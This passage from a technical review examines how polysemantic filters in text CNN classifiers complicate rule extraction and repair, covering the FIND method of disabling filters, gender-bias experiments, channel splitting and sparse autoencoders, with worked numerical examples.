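These conditions refer to numbered filters, so Bologna translates them into n-grams by listing every n-gram that satisfies each one. In a companion experiment with 100 filters, one rule for the positive class required one filter to reach its threshold and five others to stay below theirs. The first condition covered 1,218 two-word phrases, and the other five ruled out 12,730. Such lists include all of a filter's patterns, but they are far too long to be useful as explanations. Sorting the n-grams into patterns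 would shorten the lists, and for a single review it is enough to print the n-gram that activated the filter most strongly.

### One rule, two patterns

Suppose a rule says "if filter 7 exceeds 3, then positive", and filter 7 has two patterns. Pattern A is emphatic praise such as "am so grateful", and pattern B is phrases that begin with "go wrong". An analyst applies the network to reviews from a new website, where people write "things go wrong" as often as "can't go wrong". Filter 7 exceeds 3 in 200 reviews, with these invented results:

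| Pattern in the review | Reviews | Network predicts positive | Actually positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 145 | 141 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Total | 200 | 190 | 166 |

The rule is faithful to the network, because the two agree on 190 of the 200 reviews. But it doesn't describe the reviews definitely, because a reader can't tell which phrases to look for. For example, the label "praise" wouldn't lead a reader to look for "go wrong".

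The rule becomes definite when the analyst rewrites it as "if the review contains pattern A or pattern B, then positive". It still covers the same 200 reviews if every phrase scoring above 3 belongs to one of the two patterns. If the clustering left some phrases out, the new rule misses them, so the analyst should measure again how often the rule agrees with the network.

Rewriting the rule also makes it possible to check each pattern separately. Pattern A is good evidence of a positive review, because 141 of its 150 matches are positive, but pattern B is right only half the time. This difference is not visible in the overall figure of 83 percent.

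With three such filters, the ambiguity multiplies. A rule that requires all three to exceed their thresholds means

$$(A_1 \text{ or } B_1) \text{ and } (A_2 \text{ or } B_2) \text{ and } (A_3 \text{ or } B_3)$$

Choosing one pattern from each bracket gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, from "$A_1$ and $A_2$ and $A_3$" to "$B_1$ and $B_2$ and $B_3$". In general, the number of readings is the product of the filters' pattern counts.

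Only conditions that require a filter to reach its threshold multiply the number of ways to read a rule. A condition that requires a filter to stay below its threshold has only one reading, which is that neither of the filter's patterns occurs. Another rule from Bologna's companion experiment requires three filters to reach their thresholds and five to stay below theirs. If each filter had two patterns, the rule would have eight readings and would also require ten patterns to be absent.

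Keeping the brackets is usually better than writing out the eight readings, because the brackets contain only six patterns. The analyst can then count how often each reading occurs. Bologna's rule covered 404 training reviews, an average of about 50 per reading, but some readings may never occur, and the analyst can drop those.

The ambiguity remains in more compact rules that require at least M of N conditions to hold. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), a study of image networks, recommends such rules for the final layer. If each filter responds to two patterns, 12 different pairs of patterns can satisfy a rule that requires at least two of three filters (three pairs of filters, with four combinations each). The study therefore combines these rules with a separate method for explaining the hidden units.

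### Faithful, readable and true

These examples involve three separate standards. An explanation has high fidelity if it gives the same predictions as the network. It is readable if a person can use it to tell which texts it covers. And it is true about its subject if, for example, the phrases it lists as praise really are praise.

An explanation can meet one standard and fail the others. Bologna's list of 1,218 phrases is an exact translation of one rule's condition, but it is hardly readable. That rule also classified a review that called a film "not very compelling" as positive, because the two-word phrase "very compelling" leaves out the "not". If the network made the same mistake, the rule was faithful to the network but wrong about the review. Aubakirova and Bansal's finding about punctuation is readable and well supported by the politeness scores, but they didn't measure how closely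 their list of strategies matches the network's predictions.

It is sometimes easy to check without the network whether an explanation is true of the subject matter. Libovický looked up his extracted words in a dictionary of positive and negative words. About 60 percent were listed, and for more than 99 percent of those, the dictionary's label matched the sign of the filter's output weight. This is good evidence that the words carry the right sentiment, but the rules built from them still scored six points lower than the network.

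A study that doesn't name any units shows how easily truth about the subject can pass for fidelity. Marzban and Crick (2020), in *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*, trained a CNN with two convolutional layers on 50,000 film reviews, keeping a tenth of them for testing. They then ranked all 23,363 words by importance to the first layer, which had 32 filters with five slots each. If $w_i$ is entry $i$ of a word's vector and $f_{jki}$ is the matching weight in slot $k$ of filter $j$, the word's importance is

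$$\sum_{j,k,i} |w_i\, f_{jki}|$$

They trained new networks on parts of the vocabulary, with these results:

| Words kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 85.33% |
| The most important 5% | 84.42% |
| A random 5% | 64.29% |
| All except the most important 5% | 74.52% |

The 1,169 most important words were nearly enough, and using only those words cut training time by more than half. Marzban and Crick interpret this as insight into the original model's logic.

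But the formula uses very little of what the filters learned. Since $|w_i f_{jki}| = |w_i|\,|f_{jki}|$, it simplifies to

$$\sum_i |w_i|\, A_i, \qquad A_i = \sum_{j,k} |f_{jki}|$$

The filters affect the ranking only through the 100 totals $A_i$, one for each entry of the word vectors. These totals discard the weights' signs and which weights belong to the same filter. For example, if a slot has the weights (1, 1), a word with the vector (3, −3) adds nothing to the filter's score, but this slot adds 6 to the word's importance.

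If the totals are similar, the ranking mainly reflects the length of each word's vector, and random filters might pick almost the same words. Marzban and Crick compared their selection with randomly chosen words, but not with words picked by random filters or with the most frequent words. Their experiment shows that a small vocabulary contains most of the information about whether a film review is positive, which would be true whether or not the filters were monosemantic.

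## Repairing a classifier by switching filters off

A person who knows what a filter detects can judge whether the classifier should use it, and could switch off a filter that detects customers' names, for example. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) ran the fullest test so far of whether people can repair text CNNs this way. Their networks each had 30 filters, ten each for windows of two, three and four words. They trained three networks per task from different random seeds and averaged the results, so some of their filter counts are fractions.

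### The procedure

FIND, which stands for Feature Investigation and Disabling, has four steps:

1. For each filter, collect the n-grams that max-pooling selected in the training texts. Print them as a cloud in which a higher pooled value gives larger type.
2. Show the cloud to ten crowd workers and ask which class it suggests. They may answer that it could be either.
3. Compare the majority's answer with the class that the filter's output weights favor. If the two differ, switch the filter off.
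4. Keep the remaining filters as they are and train the output layer again on the original data, so that it makes full use of them.

Step 3 uses a masking matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ of the same shape as the output weights:

$$\mathbf{o} = (\mathbf{W}\odot\mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathbf{b}$ holds one constant per class. At first $\mathbf{Q}$ contains only ones. Setting column $j$ of $\mathbf{Q}$ to zero removes filter $j$ from every class score.

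A filter can fail because its cloud suggests the wrong class or no class at all. For example, one printed cloud contains "love my" and "loves his". In a sentiment classifier, this filter fails if its weights favor the negative class. In a product-category classifier, it fails whatever its weights are, because people love products in every category.

The word clouds have no threshold, so they include n-grams that a threshold would remove, though in small type. They also don't separate a filter's patterns. If a filter has two patterns, both appear in the same cloud, and the workers' majority vote gives one answer for both.

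### Can crowd workers judge a filter?

The first experiment tested whether the workers' judgements predict how useful a filter is. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained the classifiers on only 500 Yelp reviews for sentiment and 100 Amazon reviews for sorting products into four categories, so that some filters would be poor. On Yelp, workers could say that a cloud "mostly" or "partially" conveys a sentiment, and each filter got a score from −2 to 2 for how well the answers matched its weights. The researchers ranked the 30 filters by average score and then switched them off in groups of ten. The table gives the macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally.

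| Filters switched off | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Top ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Bottom ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Top and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Top and bottom | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Middle and bottom | 0.705 | 0.754 |

On both datasets, switching off the top ten filters hurt performance most and switching off the bottom ten hurt it least, so the workers clearly picked up real differences between filters from the word clouds. The improvement on Yelp from removing the bottom ten is less convincing, because it is only 0.011 and the standard deviation across the three networks was about 0.04.

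Ranking the filters by the difference between their output weights, without human input, might have worked as well. Two printed examples suggest this. A filter from the middle group has weights of 0.137 and −0.135 for the two classes, a difference of 0.272, while one from the bottom group has 0.209 and 0.385, a difference of 0.176. Only the difference affects the prediction, so the second filter has less influence at the same pooled value. Two filters are weak evidence, but the comparison would have been easy to make for all 30.

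The method worked less well on LSTMs. Their units don't select a single phrase, so the word clouds showed the words that contributed most to each unit. On Yelp, switching off the middle ten units lowered the macro F1 from 0.799 to 0.785, while switching off the top ten lowered it only to 0.798. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that these word clouds didn't accurately show what the units detected. The method's success with CNNs therefore probably depends on max-pooling, which selects one phrase per filter.

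### Filters that only work on the training data

FIND worked best for removing filters that had learned coincidental patterns in the training data. One classifier was trained to tell atheist from Christian posts in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. Many of the words it associated most strongly with atheism were names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Schneider, which are useless for classifying text from other sources.

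On average, 14.33 of the 30 filters were switched off based on the workers' answers. Macro F1 on other posts from 20 Newsgroups fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on a separate collection of web pages about religion it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. Most of the gain came from the atheist pages, where F1 rose by about 15 percentage points.

Switching filters off helped less when the accidental patterns a classifier had learned were less obvious. In a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues switched off six filters based on the workers' answers. One of them responded to "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this", which often occurs in positive reviews but isn't praise. Macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on mixed products, but fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing. The researchers explain that most of the filters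 were already relevant, so the classifier needed little repair.

Neither test includes a control with the same number of randomly chosen filters switched off. Random removal is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.068 on the religion pages, but it could contribute to gains of 0.004 or 0.006.

### Gender bias and mixed filters

The remaining experiment was an attempt to reduce gender bias in two classifiers. The first, trained on the Biosbias dataset, reads a short biography and predicts whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse. Most of the surgeons in the dataset are men and most of the nurses are women, so the classifier tends to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. The second detects abusive language in the Waseem dataset and tends to label harmless texts about women as abusive.

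To measure the bias, the researchers compared the error rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women with the overall rate:

$$\text{gap} = |r - r_{\text{men}}| + |r - r_{\text{women}}|$$

Suppose the classifier mistakes 10 percent of all surgeons for nurses, but 4 percent of the male surgeons and 24 percent of the female surgeons. These two rates differ from the overall rate by 0.06 and 0.14, so the gap is 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20. In Biosbias, mistaking a surgeon for a nurse is a false positive, and mistaking a nurse for a surgeon is a false negative. In Waseem, a false positive is a harmless text labelled abusive.

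| Dataset and who chose the filters | Filters off | False positive gap | False negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosbias, none off | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biosbias, crowd | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biosbias, one strict annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Waseem, none off | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Waseem, crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Waseem, one strict annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

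On Biosbias, the crowd's choices more than halved the false negative gap. But the workers also kept filters whose n-grams combined gender with occupation, such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". The instructions told them not to treat gender words as a sign of either class, so a worker who ignored "his" was left with "surgical expertise", which suggests a surgeon. The question could therefore identify filters that detect only gender words, but it was poorly suited to identifying mixed ones.

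Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore asked one annotator to switch off every filter whose prominent n-grams contained gender words, even if they also contained occupation words. The annotator switched off 12 filters, barely more than the crowd's 11.33, but both gaps fell much further, so the choice of filters evidently mattered more than the number.

The researchers call the drop in accuracy slight. Macro F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.933, but the share of wrong predictions rose by about a third, from 4.9 to 6.6 percent.

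On Waseem, the crowd's choices made the bias worse. Many of the filters the crowd kept again had mixed n-grams, such as "these girls are terrible". Under the strict rule, the annotator switched off 18 of the 30 filters, and both gaps fell below their original values. But the reductions were small compared with the variation between networks and, unlike on Biosbias, neither gap was significantly lower than under both alternatives. F1 for the abusive class fell from 0.682 to 0.614.

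Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because the dataset's abusive class includes sexist texts. "These girls are terrible" is sexist because it combines a word for women with an insult. A filter that detects this combination helps the classifier recognize abuse, even if it also responds too strongly to harmless remarks about girls.

### Two kinds of information or two patterns?

A filter can mix gender and occupation in two ways, which call for different repairs. Suppose filters C and D both count toward the surgeon class. Filter C has a two-word window and adds 3 for "his" in the first slot and 4 for "surgical" in the second, but nothing for "her" or "nursing". Filter D gives 6 to "he enjoys" and "surgical expertise" and 0 to every other phrase. Each of the four biographies below includes a phrase such as "his surgical" or "her nursing", includes either "surgical expertise" or "nursing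 expertise", and says what he or she enjoys.

| Biography | Filter C | Filter D |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 3 + 4 = 7 | 6 |
| Female surgeon | 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 |
| Male nurse | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 |
| Female nurse | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

Filter C has one pattern, a male pronoun followed by a surgical word, which carries two kinds of information. It scores female surgeons lower than male ones. Filter D has two separate patterns, so it is polysemantic in the strict sense. It scores male and female surgeons equally, because max-pooling keeps only the highest score and "he enjoys" adds nothing once "surgical expertise" has scored 6. But it produces as much evidence that a male nurse is a surgeon as it does for an actual surgeon.

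Sorting the detections into clusters would help with D, whose gendered phrases are separate from its useful ones, but not with C, whose strongest detections all contain both "his" and "surgical". Repairing C would require changing its weights so that "his" and "her" add the same amount. A masking matrix can do neither, because it keeps or removes the whole filter.

The mixed n-grams that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report, including those about abuse, are all of the first kind. The researchers don't describe a filter with separate gender and occupation patterns. Their networks may well have had such filters, but FIND wouldn't necessarily have revealed them. Workers who ignored the gender words in D's word cloud would have seen only "surgical expertise" and kept the filter.

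Some of the filters that the annotator removed may also not have been biased. A word cloud shows that "his" occurs in a filter's n-grams, but not that it adds anything to the score. If "his" and "her" both add 0.1, the filter is harmless and removing it only lowers accuracy. The researchers could have checked this, because they built the clouds with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's value among the input words. According to the formula in their appendix, each word of the winning n-gram gets its slot score plus an equal share of the bias term. But they used these numbers only to find where each n-gram begins and ends.

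The FIND paper lists the second kind of mixing as a limitation. Citing Jacovi and colleagues, it says that deciding whether to disable a filter is hard when some of its patterns are useful and others harmful. It recommends combining FIND with text representations that keep different kinds of information apart. Splitting the filter would be another remedy.

### How a repair can increase bias

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call the increased bias on Waseem unexpected and don't explain it. One possible cause is the last step, which retrains the output layer on the same biased data. If a mixed filter is still on, retraining can give it more weight to make up for the filters that were switched off.

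Suppose filter C has an output weight of 0.5, and filter E adds 2 to the score of every surgeon, male or female. A male surgeon gets 0.5 × 7 + 2 = 5.5, and a female surgeon gets 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, a difference of 1.5. The workers find E's cloud meaningless and switch it off. Training then raises C's weight to 0.8, which gives the male surgeon 5.6, close to the original score. The female surgeon gets only 3.2, so the difference has grown to 2.4.

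If E had added 2 for men only, the difference would have been 3.5 before the repair, and the same change would have reduced it to 2.4. Whether the repair helps therefore depends on what the removed filters detected. The crowd may have removed mostly gendered filters on Biosbias and mostly neutral ones on Waseem. Measuring the gaps after masking but before retraining the output layer would test this explanation.

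### Editing units after FIND

FIND has had few direct successors. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair a language-processing model. FIND was the only one in which people judged learned features, while in most of the others they judged words or labels. According to the survey, no one had compared ways of updating a model after such feedback.

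Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni write that FIND works better on significant faults than on less obvious ones, and give gender bias in abuse detection as an example of a significant fault. That is an odd choice, since the crowd made matters worse in that case. The names in the atheism classifier would have been a better example.

The method is also more laborious for larger models, since BERT has 768 features before its output layer, compared with 30 filters here. One way to reduce the work is to train an output layer that uses only a few features, as *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) does for BERT classifiers of sentiment and toxic comments. Another is to let an algorithm choose which features to switch off. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) estimates how necessary and sufficient each feature in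 a classifier's last layer is for the label, and uses a mask of ones and zeros much like FIND's. Such a mask can still only keep or drop a mixed feature as a whole.

The closest later counterpart to FIND is SHIFT, which avoids mixed units by editing finer-grained features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and tests it on biographies from the same source as Biosbias. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small transformer, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They then used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the transformer's activations as a larger set of features, 67 of which mattered for the classifier. After reading examples for each feature, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero.

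They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 percent is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
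| The same, then trained again | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column gives the accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge individual neurons by reading, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Switching off neurons worked much less well than switching off features, even with gender labels to guide the choice. This is the best available evidence that mixed units limit this kind of repair, though 55 neurons may have been too few.

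Training again on the biased data did no harm here and slightly reduced the influence of gender. This fits the explanation suggested for Waseem, because training has little left to strengthen once nearly all the gendered features are gone.

Most later versions of SHIFT do without a human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model instead, and found that scores with and without its judgements correlated at 0.81. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) selects features by their measured effect on the unwanted signal, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) selects those that contribute most to predicting it. These two methods are quicker, but they need labels for the unwanted signal, so someone must already suspect it. FIND can reveal a problem that no one anticipated, such as a filter that responds mainly to names. *Scalable Circuit Learning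 for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still identifies the gendered features by hand, and reports using fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

*UNMASK* (2026) takes another approach that does not examine hidden units. A language model proposes surface patterns in the input, each written as an exact true-or-false test. The method keeps a pattern only if it is statistically associated with a label and if rewriting texts to remove it changes the classifier's predictions. The test then identifies a harmful pattern regardless of which units detect it.

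Rewriting documents can also test a unit's description before anyone switches the unit off. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this test on detectors of AI-written text. A language model paraphrased documents to remove only what a feature's description mentions. The change in the detector's output and the feature's calculated importance had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 on one dataset and 0.36 to 0.62 on another.

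For a text CNN, the same test could be as simple as changing "his surgical expertise" to "her surgical expertise" and comparing the filter's scores. If the scores are equal, the filter isn't using the pronoun, so there is no reason to remove it for gender bias.

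## Separating the patterns of a filter

Switching a filter off, as FIND does, removes all of its patterns. An analyst who wants to keep one pattern and drop another has to separate them, either inside the trained network or by training something new. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from image networks and transformers.

### Sorting without changing the network

The mildest remedy leaves the network alone and records which pattern activated a unit. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this for image networks. They assumed that a unit with two meanings draws on different units in the layer below for each meaning. For unit $k$ and each unit $i$ in the layer below, they calculated

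$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

which is the lower unit's activation times the effect of a small change in it on unit $k$. Each of the 100 images that activated the unit most thus got a list of contributions, and K-means divided the lists into two clusters. They call each cluster a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the cluster whose average list is closest to its own.

One ResNet-50 unit separated into a lipstick cluster and a boar cluster. By CLIP similarity, the clusters were more coherent than clusters based on the activations of the unit's own layer, which also vary with things the unit ignores. For example, with a unit that detects vegetation on the horizon, the layer's activations changed with the boats or airplanes in the picture. No people judged the clusters, and K-means with two clusters would split even a unit with only one meaning.

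For a one-layer text CNN, the approach of Dreyer and colleagues is almost the same as what Jacovi and colleagues did in 2018. The derivative of a filter's score with respect to an entry of a word vector is the matching weight, so each contribution is an entry times its weight. Adding up the contributions within each slot gives the slot activation vector. The approach looks more useful for deeper text CNNs, where a unit's activation no longer splits into word scores but one can still cluster the contributions of the channels below it.

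### Splitting a trained unit

Virtual neurons are only labels, and the next layer still receives a single number. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) changes the network to give each meaning its own channel. The work uses the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects.

One method for finding polysemantic channels starts with channels that matter for two classes. A channel matters for a class if it accounts for more than 3 percent of the class score in more than 75 percent of that class's training images. Such a channel may just detect something the classes share, like fur, so the method also computes, for each class, the average contribution of every channel in the previous layer. It counts the channel as polysemantic if the contributions for the two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5.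 Channel 1660, for example, mattered for digital clocks and cauliflower, with a similarity of 0.47.

They then replaced the channel with three copies in a new layer:

1. The clock copy loses its connections to previous-layer channels that contribute mainly to cauliflower.
2. The cauliflower copy loses its connections to those that contribute mainly to clocks.
3. A residual copy keeps only the connections that belong to neither group.

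The network adds the clock and cauliflower copies and subtracts the residual. If $A$ is the part of the activation that comes from clock connections, $B$ the part from cauliflower connections and $S$ the shared part, the result is the original activation:

$$(A + S) + (B + S) - S = A + B + S$$

This works as long as no ReLU acts on the copies before the network adds them up.

Hesse and colleagues split every channel that met their criterion and measured the copies' activation on new images as a percentage of the original channel's.

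| Images show | Copy for concept 1 | Copy for concept 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each copy thus responds to its own concept and hardly to the other. The percentages for the two copies, minus the residual, should total 100 in each row according to the formula, but they total 105 and 104, and the paper doesn't explain this small discrepancy. The separation was incomplete in places. An image optimised to excite the clock copy of channel 1660 still contained faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because both copies kept the shared connections.

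The method has been demonstrated on one layer of one network, for two concepts at a time, with hand-picked cut-offs. It also defines concepts by class labels, which rules out most of the filters that Jacovi and colleagues described. A filter that detects "am so grateful" and "go wrong" matters only for the positive class, so it would never be a candidate for separation. To apply the method to a text filter, one would have to define the concepts by two clusters of detections instead of two classes.

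### The refund filter in two parts

The refund filter illustrates what such a split would do in a text CNN, using invented numbers rather than a published test. The contributions are (4, 1) for "refund please" and (1, 4) for "totally useless". Their cosine similarity is 8/17 (0.47), so the filter counts as polysemantic by the criterion above. One copy of the filter keeps slot 1 and the other keeps slot 2. No residual is needed because the slots share nothing.

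| N-gram | Original filter | Copy with slot 1 | Copy with slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund please | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| totally useless | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| totally please | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| refund useless | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The copies' scores add up to the original filter's score for every phrase. If the network adds them before max-pooling, its output stays the same, but the output layer still receives only a 5 for either phrase. The output layer needs a separate pooled value from each copy to treat the patterns differently.

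As a side effect, separate pooling can increase a filter's contribution to the output. In a review that contains both "refund please" and "totally useless", the original filter has a pooled value of 5. After the split, the slot-1 copy takes its 4 from "refund please" and the slot-2 copy takes its 4 from "totally useless", for a total of 8. With an output weight of 0.5, the filter's contribution to the negative class rises from 2.5 to 4.

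Adjusting the output weights can't undo this. If the copies have the weights $u$ and $v$, keeping a total of 5 for each phrase alone requires $4u + v = 5$ and $u + 4v = 5$. The only solution is $u = v = 1$, which gives 8 for both phrases together. In general, if $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of the two copies for n-gram $i$,

$$\max_i (a_i + b_i) \;\le\; \max_i a_i + \max_i b_i$$

so with unchanged weights, separate pooling can raise the total but never lower it. Weak matches can add up in the same way. If one phrase has slot scores of (2, 0) and another (0, 2), the original filter gives 2, below the threshold of 3, while the copies together give 4.

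### A real filter is harder to split

The published slot scores of the Yelp filter provide a more realistic test. The centroids of its two clusters are (0.75, 1.97, 2.79) and (2.87, 2.17, 0.12), with a cosine similarity of 0.54. This filter is the standard example of a polysemantic text filter, yet it would be classed as having a single meaning under a cut-off of 0.5. Hesse and colleagues chose that cut-off for image classes, and there is no reason to expect it to suit slot scores.

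Splitting the filter anyway by their rule for dropping connections leaves slots 2 and 3 in the praise copy and slots 1 and 2 in the "go wrong" copy. The copies still share slot 2 because both patterns use it.

| N-gram | Original filter | Slots 2 and 3 | Slots 1 and 2 | Slot 2, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| am so grateful | 9.93 | 7.34 | 5.86 | 3.27 |
| overall very worth | 9.92 | 6.08 | 5.70 | 1.86 |
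| go wrong when | 7.69 | 3.72 | 8.09 | 4.12 |

"Go wrong when" scores clearly higher in its own copy than in the other, but "overall very worth" scores almost as high in the wrong copy as in the right one. The copies are purer than the original filter, but neither is monosemantic.

Splitting a filter can also remove its ability to rule words out. If a copy of the electronics filter for "'m really pleased" kept only the third slot, it would lose the second slot's penalty for "not" and score "'m not pleased" just as high.

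A text CNN can avoid these problems because the winning n-gram is known. One can leave the filter and its pooling unchanged, check which cluster the winning n-gram belongs to, and send the pooled value to one of two outputs. A pooled value of 5 would go to a refund output if it came from "refund please" and to a complaint output if it came from "totally useless". If both outputs start with the filter's old weights, every prediction stays the same. Further training could then give them different weights, so the shop with one filter for billing and repairs could route its messages.

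The drawback is that a text with both phrases still registers only one of them. Phrases that lie between the clusters could also be assigned to either one. Combining Dreyer and colleagues' sorting with separate outputs is a suggestion that follows from the arithmetic, and it would need testing.

### Learning a larger set of features

A sparse autoencoder separates patterns by looking at many units together. It is a small network that turns a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of features $\mathbf{h}$, most of them zero, and then tries to recover the activations from the features:

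$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature values, so it favors descriptions with few active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. *Position* (2025) justifies favoring few features on the grounds that a single text usually contains few of the many concepts a dataset may span. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest features for each input.

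The penalty can separate patterns that share a filter if another filter responds to them differently. For example, if a second filter gives "refund please" 3 and "totally useless" 0, the two phrases produce the activations (5, 3) and (5, 0) across the refund filter and the second filter. If the features were the filters, the penalty for "refund please" would be 5 + 3 = 8. A single feature that points along (5, 3) can represent the phrase with a value of 5.83, and another that points along (1, 0) can represent "totally useless" with a value of 5. The directions must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by lengthening them. Each phrase now has its own feature, but no autoencoder could tell them apart without the second filter, because the refund filter gives both phrases 5.

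The refund filter's row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ then shows which patterns the filter responds to. The entries for the first and second features are 0.86 and 1. Both are large, which means that the filter responds to both patterns.

### Before or after pooling

An autoencoder for a text CNN could learn from the pooled values, with one list per text, or from the filter scores before pooling, with one list per window. The output layer uses the pooled values, but they mix evidence from different places. In the example, a review with both phrases has the pooled values (5, 3), the same as a review with only "refund please". The autoencoder would activate the refund feature and miss the other complaint.

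This would also spoil an edit. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend changing activations by only the difference an edit makes:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h})$$

This keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the network behaves as before unless someone edits a feature. But in the review with both phrases, setting the refund feature to zero turns (5, 3) into (0, 0), which removes a complaint that is still in the text. Deleting the words "refund please" would instead leave (5, 0).

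Before pooling, the two phrases are in separate windows and can activate separate features. A 100-word review also has 98 three-word windows, so there are far more lists to learn from. However, max-pooling discards all the values from most windows, so many of the features might describe phrases that never affect a prediction. Training only on windows that supply at least one pooled value would reduce that problem. No one seems to have published such an autoencoder for a text CNN.

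### Results on transformer text classifiers

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the features this process produces as highly monosemantic. The results on text classifiers are more mixed.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) compared several methods on seven transformers and four datasets, including news topics and film reviews. Each method used 20 concepts to describe a classifier, far fewer than most autoencoders have. The methods included a standard sparse autoencoder and the paper's own ClassifSAE, which trains the autoencoder jointly with a small classifier on some of its features and penalises features active in more than 10 percent of the texts in a training batch.

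One test replaced each classifier's hidden activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. The average per model ranged from 88.9 to 98.5 percent with the standard autoencoder and from 95.9 to 98.4 percent with ClassifSAE.

The coherence score compares the sentence embeddings of all the texts that activate a feature. A score of 0 means these texts are no more alike than random pairs from the dataset, and the unit is the standard deviation of similarity among random pairs. On the two largest models, the standard autoencoder scored about 0.06, and its features were active in more than 40 percent of the texts on average. ClassifSAE scored between 0.35 and 0.47 on all seven models.

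On BERT, ClassifSAE's concepts were more coherent than those of HI-Concept, a competing method for finding concepts with a strong effect on predictions, but they affected predictions less. ClassifSAE scored 0.45 for coherence, compared with 0.18 for HI-Concept. Removing an active concept changed BERT's prediction 10 percent of the time for ClassifSAE and 30 percent of the time for HI-Concept. The coherence score is computed automatically, and no readers checked whether the features were coherent.

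In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool for browsing the features of text classifiers. They tried it on a BERT model that sorts news into four topics, and a few people examined features in the study. A sparse autoencoder turned each token's 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which only eight could be active at a time. Users can avoid reading thousands of features by ranking them by the errors they accompany, such as technology articles that the model labels as business.

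Five PhD students who work on interpretability tested the tool. They liked it, but some doubted the autoencoder because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their behavior with their own sentences. One said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". The sample is small, but the students already knew the method, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their doubts.

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues also discusses whether classifiers work better when built on autoencoder features. A 2025 study of Gemma models found that they outperformed classifiers built on the last token's hidden state. Another 2025 study found that much of the apparent advantage disappeared when the baseline could use the activations of all tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with an ordinary supervised classifier when the target is known, and consider an autoencoder more worthwhile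 when one wants a reusable list of features for exploring many questions.

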